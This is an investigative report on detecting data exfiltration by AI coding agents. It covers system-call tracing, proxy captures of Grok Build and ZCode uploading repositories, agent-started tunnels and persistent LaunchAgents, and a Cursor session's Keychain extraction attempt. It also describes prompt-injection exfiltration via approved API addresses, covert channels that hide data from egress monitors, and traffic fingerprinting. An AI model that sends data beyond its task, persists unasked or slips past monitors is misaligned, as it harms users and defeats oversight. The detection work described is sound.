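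This is only one success, and Zheng and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the observing model would also flag an ordinary build. The model also reads text that an attacker may have written, and might follow an instruction in it.

The cost in speed was low. The researchers ran three tasks with Claude Code, each three times with AgentSight and three times without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time |
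|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%. A model's response time varies from run to run, so three repetitions are too few to measure a difference of about one second precisely, but they suggest a large slowdown is unlikely.

AgentSight discards events from processes outside the agent's process tree to keep the volume manageable, so it would lose track of work that the agent passed to a background service. The paper's claim that recording at the kernel captures every system action is therefore too strong for AgentSight itself.

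Comparing the model's replies with system calls is also useful when the two don't match. If the model asked for one file but the harness read the whole project, the cause is probably in the harness. Harnesses read some files for their own purposes, such as settings, so an investigator would first need to know which files the harness reads in a normal session.

### A tunnel and a persistent service on a Mac

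In Elastic's case, the process tree was clear but the purpose of the activity was not. The records came from a developer's Mac on 23 July 2026 and contained this sequence:

1. Claude Code was running with an option that skips permission requests.
2. A shell under Claude Code contacted a login page at a temporary public address until the page responded. It then sent a user name and password and retrieved figures labelled "spend".
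3. A program called cloudflared opened a tunnel, which is an outgoing connection to a relay that gives a service on the laptop a public web address. People outside could then reach the service without any change to the firewall.
4. A process under the agent installed LaunchAgents, which are files that tell macOS to start programs automatically. They kept the tunnels running and started a monitoring program every 60 seconds.

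Elastic's rule for persistence through AI tools fired at the last step. Other rules had fired on the unusual destinations, the child processes and a search for running programs, but no single rule covered the whole sequence. The records did not include cloudflared's command-line arguments, so Elastic had to reconstruct a typical command.

The sequence looks like an intruder keeping a way back into the machine. Elastic points out that it also fits a developer who asked the agent to put a local dashboard online and check that it stayed there. The tunnel services have many ordinary users, and the commands look like requests to a small web application. Elastic leaves both readings open, which seems right, because the records show that the agent's child processes exposed a local service and kept it exposed, but Elastic does not report that an outsider connected or took data. The transcript might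 settle the question, since a user's request to publish the dashboard would explain every step.

Other alerts from the same Mac show why a single event is not enough to identify theft. One recorded command read Claude Code's login token from Keychain, the macOS password store, and printed it. This is documented behaviour of Claude Code, although it looks like theft. On another machine, endpoint controls blocked a Cursor session's attempt to extract decrypted Keychain entries and filter them for other services' credentials. That attempt is much harder to explain as routine.

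### Detecting agents on Windows computers

An employer may not know which machines have coding agents. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis tested whether software on Windows laptops can find agents that the employer hasn't approved. Their central argument concerns "behavioural twins", two programs that behave identically but contact different services. A script that asks an AI model what to do and then runs commands can have the same process tree and pattern of connections as a script that queries a package registry. A detector that checks only this structure has to flag both or neither.

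The researchers wrote 12 synthetic agents. Most kept a connection to a real AI service, using an invalid key so that no prompt reached a model, and regularly ran a harmless command. The nine harmless programs were three behavioural twins, five ordinary development jobs and a Git script with an AI-related setting. The researchers ran every test five times and counted the result that occurred in most runs.

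| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter, such as Python, with an encrypted connection and a shell below it | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell below it | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, the researchers' own program | 12 | 0 |

The name list matched nothing because none of the synthetic agents was a known product. The two structural rules flagged all three twins and an npm install. Agent Detector first looks for signs that a process uses an AI model, such as a connection to a known AI service, and then checks whether the process has started a shell. With administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12 agents and again flagged no harmless program. A scan took about 154 milliseconds.

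Canale and Soulis warn that these figures overstate their program's performance. An earlier version wrongly flagged the Git script, and another missed all four agents whose providers share network addresses with unrelated sites. They corrected both faults and reran the same tests, so those five cases no longer measure how the program would perform on new cases. The tests also included so few cases that the detectors' statistical ranges overlap widely.

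Timing was a bigger problem. To identify providers on shared addresses, Agent Detector relies on Windows's temporary record of recently looked-up domain names. In a separate test, 12 agents kept their connections open for six minutes, but it could not identify any of them after 295 seconds. An agent that connected only intermittently appeared in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans. Agent Detector normally scans once an hour, so it could easily miss both kinds of agent.

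It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one that used an unfamiliar relay, and one running inside WSL 2, the Linux virtual machine that comes with Windows. An investigator who finds WSL 2 on a laptop therefore needs separate records from inside it.

Agent Detector covers less than an exfiltration test. It is designed not to read the contents of files or conversations, and it would report an approved agent that uploads too much the same way as one that behaves properly.

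### The archive in ZCode's queue

ZCode is a desktop coding agent from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. In September 2026 the developer ferstar found evidence of its uploads without having set up any recorder (*Inside ZCode*, 2026). He was freeing disk space when he noticed that ZCode's folder took up more than 700 MB. It contained a 313 MB encrypted file queued for upload and, next to it, a small readable file with details of the upload.

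That status file named one of his commercial projects. It gave the size of the project data as about 345 MB, labelled the package a "baseline", meaning a full snapshot, and recorded 564 failed attempts to upload it. ZCode's logs did not contain the destination, so ferstar unpacked the program and read its code. He reconstructed the following steps:

1. ZCode asks Z.ai's server for permission to upload. The server returns storage credentials, a size limit and a public encryption key.
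2. ZCode packs the project into an archive and encrypts it with a new random key.
3. It encrypts the random key with the server's public key.
4. It sends the result to Alibaba's cloud storage, which notifies Z.ai.

The running program also had open connections to Z.ai and to two Alibaba storage servers. These connections are consistent with the code but don't prove that the program sent a file over them.

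虎嗅网's *智谱ZCode"静默上传代码"风波升级，企业发函追责* (2026) reports that ferstar later checked his router's connection records and traffic logs and found that the 313 MB archive had never left his local network. A smaller package of about 15 KB, from a public repository with 538 files, did leave the network and was marked as received by the server. At about 28 bytes per file, this package probably did not contain the full contents of all 538 files.

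Some coverage did not clearly distinguish the two packages. Despite its headline, Tom's Hardware's *Devs say Chinese AI company silently uploaded hundreds of megabytes* reports that the large upload failed and only the 15 KB file was sent.

#### What the names, sizes and counts established

ZCode had also left a readable list of the files in a snapshot. According to DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026), the snapshot contained 42,411 files. The `.git` folder, where Git keeps a project's history, held 86.6% of the data, and source code and documents made up about 13.4%. The sizes on the list imply a total of about 345 MB, so the list probably describes the archive in the queue.

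A project's history can include passwords the developers deleted long ago and branches they never published. An agent rarely needs the whole history to answer a question about the current code. The list is therefore strong evidence that ZCode collected more than its tasks required, even though this archive never arrived.

The retry count was too high for a single accidental attempt. When ferstar deleted the archive, ZCode created it again within about half an hour and the count rose to 565. According to its code, ZCode did this because it took snapshots before each prompt and after completed tasks, which happened up to 62 times in one session. The two settings that seemed to offer a way to stop this controlled only whether the data was used for training and whether the server indexed a snapshot after receiving it.

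Other users found similar traces. Novaknown's *ZCode Could Send Your Git History to Z.AI* (2026) reports that the maintainer of a related community project found snapshot files for 12 workspaces and records of 10 uploads that the server had confirmed. These are also users' reports from their own machines, but they make a fault specific to ferstar's computer very unlikely.

#### What the encryption concealed

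Only the private key that matches the server's public key can recover the random key and open the archive. Z.ai held that private key. ferstar tried every private key on his own machine and none worked, and the ZCode program could not open the archive either.

He therefore could not check the archive against the list of files or search it for a particular password. A system-call recorder could have provided some of the missing information, because ZCode had to open the original files before encrypting them. The record would have contained their paths, but not proof that every file ended up in the archive.

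Encryption also prevented users from checking what happened after an upload. Stan (2026) stresses in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* that only Z.ai could open the data or say whether it still existed. A user could have compared an archive's size and encrypted contents with a copy, but this would not have shown how Z.ai used the archive or whether it deleted it.

ferstar concludes that a key held only by the server has one purpose, which is to let the server read the code at any time. The design does prove that Z.ai could have read any archive that arrived. It doesn't prove that anyone did, and a service that writes documentation from uploaded code would need to read it too.

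#### Z.ai's explanation

Z.ai apologised on 18 September, the day ferstar published his findings. IT之家's *智谱 ZCode 宣布已删除涉事云端数据，赠送用户多张重置卡和 1 亿 Token* reports that the company attributed the uploads to codebase indexing, a feature that supported session recovery, version rollback, and Repo Wiki, which generates a guide to a project. Z.ai said that generating a wiki page in the cloud could trigger an upload, that it destroyed the data as soon as the page was ready, and that the feature had been on by default after its launch.

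The statement confirmed that uploads had happened, so evidence of them no longer depends on reverse engineering. It also gives a plausible reason for the server to hold the key. It fits less well with ferstar's finding that the code takes a snapshot before every prompt, because those snapshots have no obvious connection with generating a wiki page. DoNews notes that Z.ai had not explained exactly which files it collected, why they included the Git history, or what triggered a snapshot. Z.ai has since changed the product and commissioned an outside assessment.

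#### Chengming Technology's retraction

Chengming Technology, a small Chinese company, made a more serious accusation. According to The Indian Express, it said that ZCode had uploaded six of its workspaces, including complete source code, database passwords and employees' personal information. *遭智谱ZCode上传公司数据，承明科技发函追责* (杨, 2026) describes a letter to Z.ai in which the company cited its own forensic investigation and demanded an answer by 10 October. Chengming also questioned in the letter whether Z.ai had really fixed the problem, because it had detected an upload in the early hours of 18 September. That argument was weak even before the retraction, because Z.ai did not announce the fix until 17:44 that day, as 虎嗅网 reports.

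On 21 September Chengming withdrew its statement, saying that it had "wrong evidence", but did not explain what was wrong. It may have mistaken a queued archive for a completed upload, but nobody has confirmed this. The six workspaces should no longer count as evidence of exfiltration. The retraction doesn't affect ferstar's findings, which came from a different machine and agree with Z.ai's admission that ZCode uploaded repository data.

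## What network traffic shows

Data has to cross a network to leave a machine, so network traffic is the most direct evidence of exfiltration. Lan and colleagues used traffic rather than the agent's answers to decide whether an attack had succeeded. An investigator can observe traffic at three depths.

| Depth | What the investigator records | What it can prove | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
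| Destinations and volumes | The address, time and byte count of each connection | That the machine contacted a server, and the most data it could have sent there | What the data was and, often, which program sent it |
| Timing and size patterns | The size, direction and time of each encrypted packet | Nothing for certain, though a trained classifier can estimate which model or task produced the traffic | Whether anyone had agreed to the transfer |
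| Decrypted content | Each request in full, with the server's reply | That particular data went out, and whether the server accepted it | What the recipient did with the data |

Byte counts are particularly useful for ruling out uploads. For example, ferstar could rule out an upload of ZCode's 313 MB archive because the connection carried only 15 KB. This reasoning works only if the count covers every route off the machine.

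Destinations are harder to interpret. Canale and Soulis point out that a network record doesn't identify the process that opened a connection, and that many AI services share addresses with unrelated sites. Encrypted Client Hello, a newer feature, can also hide the server's name. A company's network records omit traffic from laptops on other networks.

### How an intercepting proxy works

Programs normally encrypt their web traffic and check the server's certificate, which proves that they have reached the right server. They accept a certificate if an authority they trust has signed it. An intercepting proxy takes advantage of this check on a machine the investigator controls:

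1. The investigator creates a new certificate authority and tells the operating system to trust it.
2. The investigator starts the agent with a setting that sends its traffic through the proxy.
3. When the agent asks for the vendor's server, the proxy presents its own certificate in the vendor's name. The agent accepts it because the new authority has signed it.
4. The proxy decrypts and records the request, then sends it to the real server over a second encrypted connection. The reply comes back the same way.

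*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) covers 1,911 releases of five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The researchers ran each release once in a fresh container and captured the request it sent to its model. With such a collection, an investigator can compare a suspicious request with a clean one. But the working folder was empty, so these runs could not have revealed an upload of project files.

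### The Grok Build capture

In July 2026, cereblab used the free program mitmproxy to examine Grok Build 0.2.93, running on a Mac and signed in with an ordinary consumer account. The first test project contained fake secrets and a different canary in each file. The proxy logged each request's destination and size and the server's response, and saved the content of requests to xAI.

The traffic fell into two streams. Requests to `/v1/responses` carried the conversation with the model, and requests to `/v1/storage` uploaded files. Both went to the same host, `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com`, so a log of destinations alone would not have distinguished them. cereblab could separate them only because the intercepting proxy decrypted the paths.

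#### Files the agent read

One 48,070-byte request to the model contained a fake API key and a fake database password exactly as they appeared in the project's secrets file, which was unsurprising because the agent had opened that file. However, cereblab also found the secrets in a session archive that Grok Build prepared for storage, and that copy was not necessary for the model's answer.

The result doesn't prove that Grok Build never removes secrets. The fake values didn't have the format of real keys, and cereblab acknowledges that a filter might recognise keys that do.

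In a control run, cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" without reading any files. The canary from an unread file did not appear in the requests to the model. Someone who looked only at those requests would have concluded that unread files stayed on the machine.

#### The 12 GB repository

cereblab then tested repositories of increasing size, from 64 MB to about 12 GB. The files contained random data, which a program can't compress, so the size of an upload would reflect the amount of data in it. The log of the largest test contained these requests:

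| Stream | Requests | Bytes sent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 196,705 |
| Storage, in chunks of about 75 MB | 73 | 5,476,083,317 |
| Storage, smaller requests | 10 | 144,688 |

Dividing the bytes in the large chunks by the bytes sent to the model gives the ratio:

5,476,083,317 ÷ 196,705 ≈ 27,839

cereblab rounds this to 27,800. Including the smaller storage requests adds less than one to the result. The server accepted every storage request.

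Requests totalling 197 KB can't contain 5.48 GB of random data, so the model can't have received most of what left the machine. Although cereblab did not keep the exact prompt from the session, the size of the requests rules out the model having read the repository in bulk.

The order of the requests also suggested that the uploads came from the harness. During the session the account reached its free usage limit, and the server began refusing requests to the model with a "too many requests" error. Of the 83 storage requests, 76 succeeded at or after the first refusal, so the uploads didn't depend on the model answering.

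The exact ratio has little meaning beyond this session. cereblab stopped the capture mid-upload, when a little under half of the repository's volume had been sent. If all 12 GB had been sent, the ratio would have been about 61,000. The usage limit also kept traffic to the model small, since the log contains four refusals and only five requests to the model. In a project of ordinary size, the two streams could easily be similar in volume, so an investigator can't use 27,800 as a threshold for suspicion.

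#### A file recovered from a bundle

The 12 GB test did not show which files were uploaded. The proxy detected the chunks leaving, but cereblab could not decompress the upload to look for a particular file. The repository's files were by far the most likely source of the 5.48 GB of data, but in principle it could have been repeated copies of a few files or data from elsewhere on the disk.

In a later run on a real project, cereblab copied a file list that Grok Build had prepared before uploading. The list included a planted file that the agent had never been asked to open, and it gave each file a destination in a Google Cloud storage area named `grok-code-session-traces`. The usage limit stopped the run before Grok Build sent the files' contents, so the list is evidence only of a planned upload.

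After upgrading the account, cereblab tried again:

1. The researcher planted a new canary in one file of the project and told the agent to answer "OK" and open no files.
2. The proxy recorded an upload of 152,102 bytes to storage, which the server accepted.
3. The upload was a Git bundle, a single file that contains a repository's tracked files and their history.
4. The researcher used Git to rebuild the repository from the captured bundle. The planted file was there with its canary intact, along with the project's four recorded changes.

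The same test on an unrelated project produced a bundle of 31,743 bytes, from which cereblab recovered a different canary.

The 152,102-byte bundle was about 36,000 times smaller than the chunks from the 12 GB test, but it is much stronger evidence because it connects one known file to one request that the server accepted. Nobody has to infer the content from the size. The canary was unique, so it could not have come from another source. Anyone with the bundle can repeat the recovery, whereas the ratio depends on accepting an explanation of what the chunks contained.

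The phrase "whole repository" needs qualification. The first bundle contained 47 files, but cereblab elsewhere says the same project had 298. Files that Git doesn't track may account for the difference, but cereblab doesn't explain it. The Hacker News writes that the bundle left out ignored files that had never been committed. Git bundles work this way, but cereblab did not test whether ignored files left the machine by another route.

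Before the bundle test, cereblab switched off "Improve the model", the setting that controls whether xAI may train on a user's data. Grok Build still uploaded the repository, and xAI's server still returned a setting that enabled uploads. A user who turned off training could reasonably have believed that this also kept their code private.

A second user, wetlink, found related traces on another Mac and described them in a comment under cereblab's analysis. The local log on that Mac contained 339 entries for queued uploads from four repositories, and in one session the "repository" was the user's entire home folder. A fault limited to one machine is therefore unlikely. But queued uploads aren't always completed, as ZCode's 313 MB archive had shown.

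#### The retracted conclusion

At first, cereblab concluded that the large uploads had failed and that Grok Build had deleted them locally. The evidence came from nettop, a macOS tool that displays network use. The researcher had limited nettop to one process, which had sent less than 1 MB.

The reading missed the uploads because a separate process sent them. Some uploads went straight to Google's addresses, so counting only the traffic to xAI's host would have missed those too. The proxy later recorded gigabytes of accepted uploads, and cereblab withdrew the conclusion.

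The emptying of Grok Build's local upload queue is also weak evidence that files were sent, because the queue empties both when an upload succeeds and when the program gives up on it. An earlier draft of cereblab's analysis used this evidence, but the published version doesn't rely on it.

An investigator can avoid the nettop mistake by measuring all the traffic leaving the machine before assigning it to processes. If the total is much larger than the sum for the known processes, the process list is incomplete.

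#### What cereblab did not prove

cereblab lists several limits to the findings:

- The captures establish that xAI received and stored the data, but not that it trained models on it.
- The 12 GB test proves that more than 5 GB left, not that a full upload of that size would have finished.
- Only the log of the 12 GB test survives. cereblab saw uploads in the smaller tests, including direct transfers to Google's storage from a 3 GB repository, but did not keep those logs.
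- Some setting or type of account might prevent the upload, since the researcher did not try every combination.
- xAI may have documented the mechanism somewhere other than the set-up materials.

The Hacker News adds that the analysis includes no claim that xAI's staff read anyone's code. None of this weakens the evidence from the bundles. xAI soon switched off the uploads on the server side. It also promised to delete the data it had received, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026).

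cereblab also compared Grok Build with other agents. The Hacker News reports that Google's Gemini sent no repository bundle in an idle test, but a usage limit interrupted its run on a realistic task. The result for Gemini is therefore weaker than the results for Claude Code and Codex, which also sent no bundle.

### When a proxy cannot read the traffic

Grok Build accepted the proxy's certificate. Some programs use certificate pinning, accepting only a certificate or authority chosen by their developer. A pinned program won't connect through the proxy, so the investigator can see only the destinations and sizes of its traffic. Pinning also protects users from attackers who try to intercept their traffic, so it isn't a sign of bad intent. An investigator may still be able to read the messages inside the program before they are encrypted, as Zheng and colleagues did with AgentSight.

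A program can also ignore the proxy setting and connect directly. This is easier to overlook than pinning because the agent keeps working and the proxy's log looks complete. Comparing the proxy's byte count with the machine's total reveals traffic that bypassed the proxy. Blocking all direct connections during the test is stricter, though it may break features the agent needs.

Encryption inside the request is a more serious obstacle. ZCode encrypted its archives before sending them, and only Z.ai had the key. A proxy would have recorded the upload, its size and its destination, but searching the upload for a canary would have found nothing.

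Compression can hide a canary in the same way, although an investigator can usually reverse it. cereblab had to decompress the session archive and rebuild the Git repository before finding the planted text. Finding no canary in the traffic is therefore weak evidence that none was sent, unless the investigator has unpacked everything that went out. If a large upload remains unreadable, the investigator can only report that its content is unknown.

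### Stolen files at an approved address

An allowlist has to include the model provider's address, and stolen files can leave through it. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes a lab test by the security company Darktrace in which a 1 GB file left a simulated company network for Anthropic's servers, at the same address that Claude Code uses for model requests.

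The test assumed that an attacker had already broken into a developer's computer and obtained the user's Claude credentials. Darktrace did not exploit a flaw in Anthropic's platform and had not seen real attackers use the method. It tested only that platform, but said that OpenAI has an equivalent file-upload service. The result still shows that traffic to an approved address isn't necessarily safe.

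An address identifies the company that runs a server, but not the customer whose account receives a file. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* describes an earlier demonstration in which the researcher Johann Rehberger used hidden instructions to make Claude send a user's data to an attacker's account with the same provider. An allowlist would have treated the attacker's account and the user's own as the same destination. An investigator with decrypted requests could check which account each request used.

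Darktrace recommends comparing the commands an agent starts and the traffic it produces with a record of its normal behaviour. An unusual balance between data sent and received would deserve attention. Grok Build's 12 GB session would have stood out, though the 31,743-byte bundle probably would not have. Coding agents resend the conversation with each request, so their outgoing traffic grows during a long session even when nothing is wrong.

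Allowlists are still worthwhile because they block transfers to unknown servers, as they did in Lan and colleagues' tests.

### What encrypted traffic reveals about an agent

Encryption hides the content of a message but not the size, direction and timing of the packets that carry it. Models usually send answers in small pieces as they generate them, so these patterns depend on the model and what it is writing. Researchers record traffic from known sessions, train a classifier on it, and test the classifier on new recordings. Most study what an eavesdropper could learn about a user, but an investigator could use the same method.

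In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded traffic between users and 50 specialised agents. Their system, AgentPrint, counts the packets and bytes in short intervals. An agent that generates an image, for example, sends some text, pauses, then transfers a large file. AgentPrint distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy and identified the agent in use with 86.7% accuracy. It was somewhat less accurate when the recordings included agents it had not seen in training.

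*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a classifier could identify the model, the type of prompt and the task of a team of agents. Most of its figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for each category.

| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
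| Which of 10 models was answering | 97.7% | 10% |
| Which of 6 types of prompt the user had sent, from the reply alone | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Which of 10 tasks a team of agents was doing | 85.3–86.0% | 10% |
| The same, from one agent's traffic | 66.5–78.0% | 10% |
| The same, after training on teams organised differently | 52.0% | 10% |

The best result for the team tasks was 90.7%. It is unclear how many recordings these results are based on, since the paper gives 2,838 in one place and 3,970 in another.

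The drop to 52% matters most for an investigator because it shows that the classifier had partly learned how the agents were organised, not only what they were doing. Updating a coding agent's harness might also make a classifier less accurate, although Pouryousef and colleagues did not test this. They also assumed that every recording belonged to a known category, and none of the categories was data theft, so high accuracy in this study doesn't mean that the method can recognise exfiltration.

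*ANT* (2026) comes closer to the investigator's problem. It collects traffic recorded on the user's side, including an example of Claude Code working with a DeepSeek model. Bursts of traffic appeared near the start of each step in the agent's work, and steps with different goals produced different patterns.

A classifier can miss most attacks and still have high accuracy, because correctly classified harmless sessions also count toward accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions are malicious, and a classifier detects 20 of them with no false alarms. It classifies 970 sessions correctly, so its accuracy is 97%, but it misses 60% of the attacks.

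False alarms are the other difficulty. *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) reports both missed exfiltration and false alarms for encrypted traffic, though it does not study AI agents. Its best classifier caught 92.85% of the transfers labelled as exfiltration (2,339 of 2,519) and wrongly flagged 12.57% of ordinary browsing sessions (150 sessions). Most of the traffic in that test was exfiltration, unlike on a normal network. If one transfer in 1,000 were exfiltration and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct.

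The test was also easier than detecting exfiltration by a coding agent. Its "exfiltration" examples were traffic from file-transfer and file-sharing programs, which the classifier had to distinguish from web browsing. A coding agent sends source files during legitimate work, so an improper upload may look much like a proper one.

Canale and Soulis point out that traffic analysis gives a probability and doesn't identify a process or user. It can help an investigator decide which sessions to examine, but it can't establish what left the machine.

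### Inspecting the content of outgoing messages

Once the content is readable, software can inspect each message before it leaves. The simplest filters look for known secrets or suspicious words. They fail when someone has encoded the data or hidden it in an ordinary-looking message to an approved address.

Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, describes a program that passes every outgoing text message through a series of checks. Each can let the message through, rewrite it, delay it or block it. Some checks remove invisible characters or replace look-alike letters with ordinary ones, which destroys data hidden in those characters without changing what a reader sees.

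The monitor also estimates how much hidden data each message could contain and limits the total for each destination. Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, uses 64 characters, so each character can carry at most 6 bits and a block of 40 counts as up to 240 bits. When the limit is reached, the monitor can delay or block further suspicious messages to that destination until more capacity becomes available.

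#### Measuring what still gets through

To test the monitor, Metere built programs that hid random bits in messages and others that tried to recover them at the receiving end. If X is a hidden bit and Y is the bit the receiver recovers, the capacity that remains is their mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that a hidden bit x and a recovered bit y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. The sum runs over all combinations of x and y. The result is 1 bit if the receiver always recovers a random bit correctly, and 0 if the recovered bit is unrelated to the hidden one. Metere ran each text test 20 times.

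| Where the data was hidden | Capacity removed by default | With every check enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, look-alike letters or the order of fields | 100% | 100% |
| Spacing, punctuation, choice of words or base64 blocks | 0% | 100% |
| The time between messages | Check not active | 100% |

Metere reports average reductions of 60.2% by default and 100% with full enforcement. The nine default results in the published table average 55.6%, so the 60.2% presumably includes tests that the table omits. The 100% applies only to the hiding methods tested. Metere acknowledges that an agent can always convey one bit by either sending a message or not sending it.

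The monitor detected all the text-based hiding methods in every trial, including those it let through by default. But these trials tested attacks, so they don't measure how often it would flag an ordinary message. Metere concedes that it can mistake a legitimate attachment or a random identifier for hidden data. For this reason, it only logs such findings by default. These false alarms would be a particular problem for coding agents, because software projects are full of hashes, encoded images and generated identifiers. Metere works for Enclawed, the company named on the paper, and an independent test with normal development work would be more informative.

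The monitor also trusts the program it runs in and inspects only what passes through it. A separate upload by the harness, such as Grok Build's storage traffic, would probably bypass the monitor.

#### Adding up small leaks

A secret can also leave in small pieces, like the split key in Lan and colleagues' experiment. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a system that combines several detectors, including canaries and a running total of suspected leakage. In one synthetic session, the score for each turn stayed low, but the running total eventually triggered an intervention.

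The system raises an alarm when any of its detectors does. This catches more leaks, but the combined false alarm rate is at least as high as that of any single detector. For example, two independent detectors that each flag 5% of harmless messages would together flag 9.75%. A lower limit on the running total also catches more leaks, including short or slow ones that a higher limit misses, but it may block more legitimate work.

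## Combining the records into a test

A transcript, a system-call record and a traffic capture of the same session can fill many of each other's gaps. In an example from *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), a tampered skill told the agent to refresh a cache by running a script. The transcript contained one command, which finished without an error. The system-call record showed that the script started the file-transfer tool curl, which opened the user's private login key and connected to an outside server.

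An investigator can look for such mismatches deliberately, using a project that contains only planted files.

### Setting up the test

The test should run in a virtual machine without real credentials, so nothing valuable can leave and the investigator can restore the same starting state before every session.

1. Create a throwaway Git repository with a different canary in each file. Plant further canaries in a file that exists only in the project's history, in a file that Git ignores, and in a file outside the project folder.
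2. Choose a task that needs only two or three of the files, and list them before the first session.
3. Start the system-call recorder, the intercepting proxy and a count of all traffic leaving the machine. Then start the agent, with full tool arguments in its log.
4. Run a control session in which the agent has to answer "OK" and read nothing.
5. Restore the starting state and run the task.
6. Copy all the records to another machine and compute a hash of each file. cereblab published such hashes for the Grok Build captures, so that others could check the files.
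7. Unpack everything that went out and search it for the canaries.

The canaries should be long and random, so that finding one in the traffic is not a coincidence. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) uses 128-bit identifiers. Even with ten million of them in use, the chance that a random string matches one is at most 10⁷ × 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 2.9 × 10⁻³².

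Canaries are less reliable among real secrets. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* gives the chance of catching a thief who takes one secret at random from m real ones and k canaries:

k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here β is the chance that the detector misses a stolen canary. With four real keys, six canaries and a perfect detector, the result is 60%, and it can fall much lower if the thief can recognise the real keys. A throwaway repository avoids this problem because m is zero.

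### Reading the results

Suppose an investigator asks an agent to correct a tax calculation in a small invented project. The records contain the following:

| File | Operating-system record | Transcript | Outgoing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| `src/tax.ts` | The agent opened it | The model read and edited it | Canary in requests to the model |
| `notes/clients.txt` | A child process of the agent opened it | Absent | Canary in an upload to another server |
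| `docs/style.md` | No process opened it | Absent | No canary |

The first file was uploaded because the model needed it, but the task didn't need the second file and no recorded tool call mentioned it. The second file's canary proves that it was uploaded too, and the process record narrows the search to whatever started that child process, such as a hook, a local tool or a script. If the canary is also uploaded in the control session, the upload doesn't depend on the task.

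Other combinations are harder to interpret.

| File record | Transcript | Canary in traffic | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | Read | Only in requests to the model | Normal if the task needed the file; otherwise, look for an instruction that sent the model there |
| Opened | Absent | Yes | Something other than a recorded read sent the content |
| Opened | Absent | No | Perhaps a local search or index, but also perhaps an upload that the investigator can't decrypt |
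| Not opened | Absent | Yes | The content came from a copy, or the recorder missed a process |
| Not opened | Absent | No | No sign that this file left in this session |

Git is a likely source of file copies. It builds a bundle from the data in the repository's `.git` folder, so an upload like Grok Build's can contain a file that no process opened directly.

A session counts as clean only if the recorders worked. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of detectors, treats a session with unreadable records as insufficient data rather than a negative result. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) points out that an agent's statement that it refused to send something isn't enough either, because the system calls may show that the agent sent it.

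### Removing one layer at a time

To find the cause, the investigator restores the starting state, removes one instruction layer and repeats the task. *SkillSentry* (2026) applies this method to skills. It runs the same task with and without a skill and reports a violation only if the skill caused a completed effect outside the skill's advertised purpose.

In the invented project, the results for `notes/clients.txt` might be:

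| Change to the configuration | Sessions in which the canary left |
|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 |
| Project instruction files removed | 5 of 5 |
| Added MCP servers removed | 5 of 5 |
| Hooks in the home folder removed | 0 of 5 |
| Hooks restored | 5 of 5 |

These results point to a hook. The last row matters because the vendor could have changed a server-side flag just as the investigator removed the hooks. If the upload returns when the investigator restores them, that explanation becomes unlikely.

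Users can't remove the vendor's system prompt, its server-side flags or the model's weights, but they can sometimes replace them. An older version of the program may contain a different prompt. Some harnesses accept several models, and Bühler and colleagues ran three in Codex so that any differences would come from the models. If an upload continues after the user switches models, the first model's weights probably didn't cause it.

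Each row has five sessions because agents behave differently from run to run even when nothing changes. Bühler and colleagues had one model check a bibliography three times for invented entries. It searched Bing and DuckDuckGo only in the third run. An investigator who had removed a layer just before that run might have blamed the removal for the new connections.

The researchers measured this variation by comparing the commands, files and servers each run used. Two runs score 1 if they used the same resources in the same proportions, and 0 if they had none in common. For GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated runs of one task averaged 0.60, while sets that mixed in runs of a very different task averaged 0.30.

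#### When two layers act together

Removing one layer at a time gives misleading results when two layers contribute to a behaviour. The outcome depends on whether the behaviour needs both layers or only one.

| Layers present | If the upload needs both | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Upload | Upload |
| Only A | None | Upload |
| Only B | None | Upload |
| Neither | None | None |

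If the upload needs both, removing either one prevents it, so an investigator who stops testing after the first success will identify only half of the cause. For example, Bühler and colleagues' experiment with malicious skills included 25 control runs that left the harmful script in place and removed only the instruction to run it. None of them raised an alert. The script was still dangerous, but it had no effect unless something told the agent to run it.

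If either of two layers can cause the exfiltration on its own, removing just one changes nothing because the other still works, so both appear harmless. The Mini Shai-Hulud worm could produce this result on a machine where it had installed both a hook and a written instruction. Auditors can instead start with as few layers as possible and add the others back one at a time, or remove layers in pairs, though there are soon too many combinations to test them all.

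### How many sessions a test needs

Suppose a hidden routine fires with probability p in each session, and the recorders always catch it when it does. The chance that it stays inactive through n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Routine fires in | Sessions for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 1 session in 10 | 29 |
| 1 session in 100 | 299 |
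| 1 session in 1,000 | 2,995 |

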